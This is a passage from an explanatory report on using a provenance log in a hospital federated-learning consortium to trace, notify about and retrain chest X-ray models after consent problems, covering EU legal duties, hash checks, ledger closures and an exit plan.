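The search for affected models should start from B's original export (entry 2), not the prepared dataset, so that it also finds any other dataset B made from that export and registered, such as test images for the device maker. Each entry lists only its parents, so a program reads the whole log once and reverses the links. The search finds 38 of the 40 models, all except the local models that A and C trained in round 1.

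The X-ray registry that Lo and colleagues built would make this search slower. A user enters a client's address and the number of one of its models, and the contract returns the data version. It has no function for looking up models by data version. Somebody would have to read all 30 of B's entries, pick out those with the faulty version, and work out from the round which shared models followed.

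The images make up 2.5% of the data, but that share is a poor measure of their influence on the 38 models. If 100 of the 400 images show pneumonia, they are nearly 10% of the consortium's 1,023 pneumonia images, and a training program that favours rare diagnoses would have used them even more often. B's staff have to count the diagnoses in the original files to find the actual number.

The Futurium paper on data sharing points out that the Data Act offers no more guidance than the European Health Data Space Regulation on unlawfully shared data that have already moved down the chain. It expresses the hope that provenance will let people limit their response to what is affected instead of throwing everything away. Provenance does allow this for the consortium's data, since B can remove 400 images instead of all 5,305. But all except two of the models descend from the faulty images, and those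 two are unfinished local models that nobody would sell.

### Finding and notifying the recipients

The log shows that all three hospitals received the shared models, because their entries list those models as parents. Entry 53 records the final model, and entry 54, signed by both the software company and the device maker, records its delivery. (These numbers exclude routine notices, such as monthly counts of erased images.) The log doesn't track the model after delivery, so only the device maker's sales records can show that, say, 60 hospitals bought the classifier through two distributors.

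A model can spread widely before anybody questions its data. The imaging network I-MED gave patient data to the AI company Annalise.ai between 2020 and 2022, according to the *Statement on closure of preliminary inquiries with I-MED, Harrison.ai and Annalise.ai* from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC. When media reports on this disclosure appeared in September 2024, a third of Australian radiologists had access to Annalise.ai's chest X-ray tool, as did clinics in Europe, the Middle East and the US, according to Information Age's *Patient data used to train Aussie startup's AI*. The regulator made inquiries until April 2025. The OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED* says the commissioner was satisfied that the data were de-identified well enough to no longer count as personal information. If the commissioner had decided otherwise, Annalise.ai might have had to contact customers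 on several continents.

Hospital B's first notice is required by the sample agreement, which gives it five working days to tell the device maker and the software company about a problem with its right to use images. Article 19 of the GDPR also requires a controller that erases personal data to tell the recipients, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In its opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) considers that this duty may include a notice from the developer of a model to an organisation that uses it.

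The device maker has its own duty under Article 20 of the AI Act. A provider with reason to think that its system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also inform the market surveillance authority and any notified body that issued a certificate for the system.

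Lawyers would have to decide whether a faulty consent form makes the classifier itself non-compliant, and the log can't help them. The device maker should at least reread its declaration of conformity. If the system processes personal data, the declaration states that the system complies with the GDPR. The EDPB doesn't treat this statement as proof of compliance, but authorities may take it into account.

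B also registers a correction as entry 55, with the number of images, the affected versions and the date of discovery. Entry 9 stays in the log with its wrong description of the consent. The consortium's search program should show entry 55 whenever someone opens entry 9, so that the next reader doesn't repeat B's mistake.

### Deciding whether to retrain

A national data protection authority can fine B, temporarily restrict its processing, or order it to erase the 400 images from the training dataset. If erasing only part of the dataset isn't possible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole dataset or of the model, provided this is proportionate. According to the EDPB, the authority may weigh the risks to patients, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of data and the feasibility of the remedy, and may consider whether the consortium can put things right by retraining the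 model. B's list of images is most valuable here, because if B could say only that some of its consent forms were out of date, the authority would have much more reason to order the erasure of the whole dataset.

The device maker and its customers may have to answer for their own conduct if the model still contains personal data. The EDPB expects an organisation that uses someone else's model to make an appropriate check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully, for example by looking at the data's source and any ruling against the developer. B's signed description and the audit report are evidence that the device maker made such a check, even though both proved wrong.

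If the consortium can show, not merely assert, that the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later operation and that the unlawful training shouldn't affect that operation. The authority could still act against B for the training. National law may be stricter, and the opinion mentions an Italian rule that unlawfully processed data cannot be used.

With 400 images, the consortium can run a much better membership test than it could for the patient with two. B tries the attack on the 400 and on 400 similar X-rays that nobody trained on. Pure guessing would be right about half the time, and with 800 images it would rarely score outside 46.5% to 53.5%. A score of 60% would be hard to square with a claim of anonymity. B has to do this before it erases the training copies and their random values, and should consult the authority first, since the test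 is itself a use of the images. (The original X-rays stay in the patients' medical records, which B keeps for their treatment.)

Even with a good test result, the consortium should retrain from the original starting model. It would still have 15,513 images to train on, and ten more rounds would take little effort compared with years of argument about whether the old model is anonymous. B can also ask the 400 patients for consent now, but that would cover only future use. The assessment is the costly part, because Article 43(4) requires a new one if the retrained model counts as a substantial modification. The authorities decide whether the old model can stay on sale in the meantime, and they should hear what hospitals would lose without it.

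B registers version 1.2, with 4,903 images, as entry 56. The 40 models from the new training are entries 57 to 96. Version 1.1 is recorded as the parent of version 1.2, so a program that follows every parent link from the new final model still reaches the 400 images. The program should therefore separately list the dataset versions the training runs used directly. For B, that is now only version 1.2, and B can show that the 400 positions in that version's tree hold the agreed filler value.

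### What the log contributes to the technical documentation

The device maker now has to present the retrained model to its notified body. The assessor starts from the technical documentation and asks for evidence supporting each part.

| Part of the documentation (Annex IV) | Log entries | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Development steps and third-party components | 4 (starting model), 5–7 (preparation programs), 11 and 12 (training and averaging programs) | Reasons for design choices; the starting model's licence |
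| Training data: provenance, scope, selection, labelling, cleaning | 1–3 (exports); 8, 10 and 56 (prepared X-rays) | Labelling instructions, consent forms, contracts, the images |
| Testing | Every fourth entry from 60 to 96 (shared models with test results) | Test images; dated and signed test reports |
| Changes over the system's life | 29, 55, 56 and 96 | The device maker's reasons for each change |
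| Human oversight, cybersecurity, monitoring after sale | None | All of it |

The log therefore supports only part of the file, and a printout of it would be hard to read. Article 21 requires the provider to give an authority the necessary information in an official EU language that the authority can easily understand. The device maker needs a written account that refers to the log entries, not just a list of hashes.

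The assessor has weaker rights of access to the model than to the datasets. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the AI Act shows that a notified body can see the model's parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable ways of checking have failed. A hash avoids much of this difficulty because the device maker can hash the model file in front of the assessor without handing the file over.

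The amendment also extended the Annex VII rules on periodic audits to medical devices. The provider must let the notified body into the premises where design, development and testing take place. For this classifier, those premises include the three hospitals, so the consortium agreement has to cover these visits too.

### Checking a file against its hash

At Hospital B, the assessor first checks the receipt for entry 56, including the signatures of the log operator and two witnesses. The assessor then draws a position at random, and the hospital supplies the image at that position with its diagnosis, random value and 13-hash proof. The assessor calculates the top hash on a separate laptop with independent software, because a program supplied by the hospital could display the expected answer without calculating it.

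If the values match, B has produced the file it registered. If they don't, the pattern of failures is usually more informative than any single failure.

| What the assessor finds | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One image fails and the others match | Somebody edited or re-saved the file, or the disk damaged it | Compare it with a backup from the time of registration |
| Every image fails | Wrong dataset version, wrong random values or a different way of building the tree | Repeat the check with the written rules and the other versions |
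| The images match, but the description in the device maker's file doesn't | Somebody copied an old description or changed it | Compare the text with the registered one line by line |
| The model file fails | The device maker converted the model for use in the product | Ask for the conversion program and repeat the conversion |

A file's hash often changes for harmless reasons. When a patient changes her name, the hospital's software may update the information stored inside the X-ray file, which changes the hash but not the picture. The device maker may round the model's parameters so that the model runs faster on a hospital computer, and the file in the product will then not match entry 96. The device maker should register the conversion program and the converted model as two further entries.

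A mismatch doesn't show who changed a file, when or why, or even that the file on the disk is the wrong one. If B's staff hashed the wrong folder in 2030, the images the assessor now has could be the ones B trained on. Backups, access records, the people who did the work or a repeat of the training may settle this.

### Networks and services that closed

A medical device certificate lasts at most five years, so an assessor will probably read the log again before 2035. The device maker may need the log until 2044, and few of the organisations and programs involved are certain to last that long.

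TradeLens, a shipping platform that Maersk and IBM announced in 2018, had far more money and members than the consortium. It ran on Hyperledger Fabric, and five of the six largest ocean carriers were using it by mid-2019, according to ABI Research. On 29 November 2022, Maersk (2022) announced that the platform would go offline by the end of March 2023, which gave customers about four months to make other arrangements. The company said it had built a viable platform but hadn't achieved the industry-wide cooperation the business needed.

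Users of the Sovrin network, a ledger for digital identities, had less time. On 8 February 2025, the Sovrin Foundation (2025) warned that its main ledger would probably shut down by 31 March, or sooner if the money ran out or the technology failed first. Usage had declined, the organisations running the nodes took little part in governance, and the trustees had inherited a $2 million debt. The foundation dissolved that May. The ledger remains available as a read-only archive that anyone can search, because a company, Trinsic, answered a request for volunteers and now maintains it (Sovrin Foundation, 2026).

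Suppliers can also withdraw support for ledger software. Chainstack, which hosts blockchain nodes, stopped supporting Fabric nodes in July 2024, according to a notice on its *Open standards for enterprise blockchain implementations* (2019). It now keeps its Fabric guide only for reference. Users of Substra's ledger mode faced a similar problem when its developers dropped it.

In these cases, a lack of money and participation did more damage than any weakness in the cryptography, though the cases don't show how often ledgers close. Having many copies didn't help Sovrin much once the organisations holding them lost interest. A transparency log run by one software company is at least as exposed to the same risk.

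A public chain is not a permanent archive either. Lüthi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the log records of their Ethereum contract "remain retrievable forever". *EIP-4444* (Kadianakis, lightclient and Stokes, 2021) proposed that Ethereum's software stop serving other nodes block data and receipts, which contain the log records, after a year. *Partial history expiry announcement* (Garnett, 2025) reports that by July 2025 all the main Ethereum programs could delete data from before September 2022, when Ethereum changed its consensus mechanism. Work on deleting old data continuously was still under way.

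Anything the 2020 contract wrote to the main network would be in the part of the history that nodes may now delete. Ethereum Foundation's *Partial history expiry tweet thread* advises developers who need old data to move to outside history providers. Anyone who kept a copy of an entry with its proof can still check it against the block's header, but a user who relied on the network to keep the only copy now depends on someone else's archive.

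### An exit plan

Under Article 18(2) of the AI Act, each member state decides how a provider's documentation stays available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes, but this doesn't cover Hospital B's consent forms or the software company's log. The members should therefore agree on an exit plan before round 1 and be able to carry it out within 30 days, since Sovrin's users had about seven weeks.

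**Exports.** After each training project, and at least once a year, the software company exports the whole log as plain text, with a readable version for authorities. The export includes the receipts, the top hashes signed by the witnesses, the public keys, the certificates that show whose keys they were, the written rules for building the hash trees and the source code of the checking program. About 100 entries would fit in an email. The 20 shared models from both training projects would take up about two gigabytes if the network is ResNet50. The X-rays, the random values and the local models stay in the hospitals.

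**Independent time stamps.** An outside trust service puts a qualified electronic time stamp on each export. If someone later steals the log operator's key and signs a false history, the time stamp shows that the real one existed first. Signature and hash methods also become easier to break over time, so the keeper has to hash the entire export with a stronger method and obtain a new time stamp before experts expect the old method to fail. If the keeper waits until someone has broken the old method, a forger could already have produced a convincing substitute.

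Everyone should keep the public keys, but the members should destroy their private signing keys when the log closes so that nobody can sign new statements under an old name. The hospitals must take the most care of their random values and keep a backup at a second site that takes two people to open. If B lost all its random values in 2035, it would still have the images and the log but could no longer show that the images match the log.

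The consortium should name a keeper for the record in its contract and pay for the service in advance. Sovrin's ledger found a caretaker only after the foundation had decided to close it. One of the universities that act as witnesses would be a good choice, with a second copy at the device maker. The device maker has the strongest legal reason to preserve the record, but after an accident it might also have a reason to remove parts that count against it.

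Once a year, someone who didn't work on the project should open the latest export on a computer without an internet connection and check one receipt, one shared model and, at a hospital, one X-ray. If they need the software company's help to do this, something is missing from the export.
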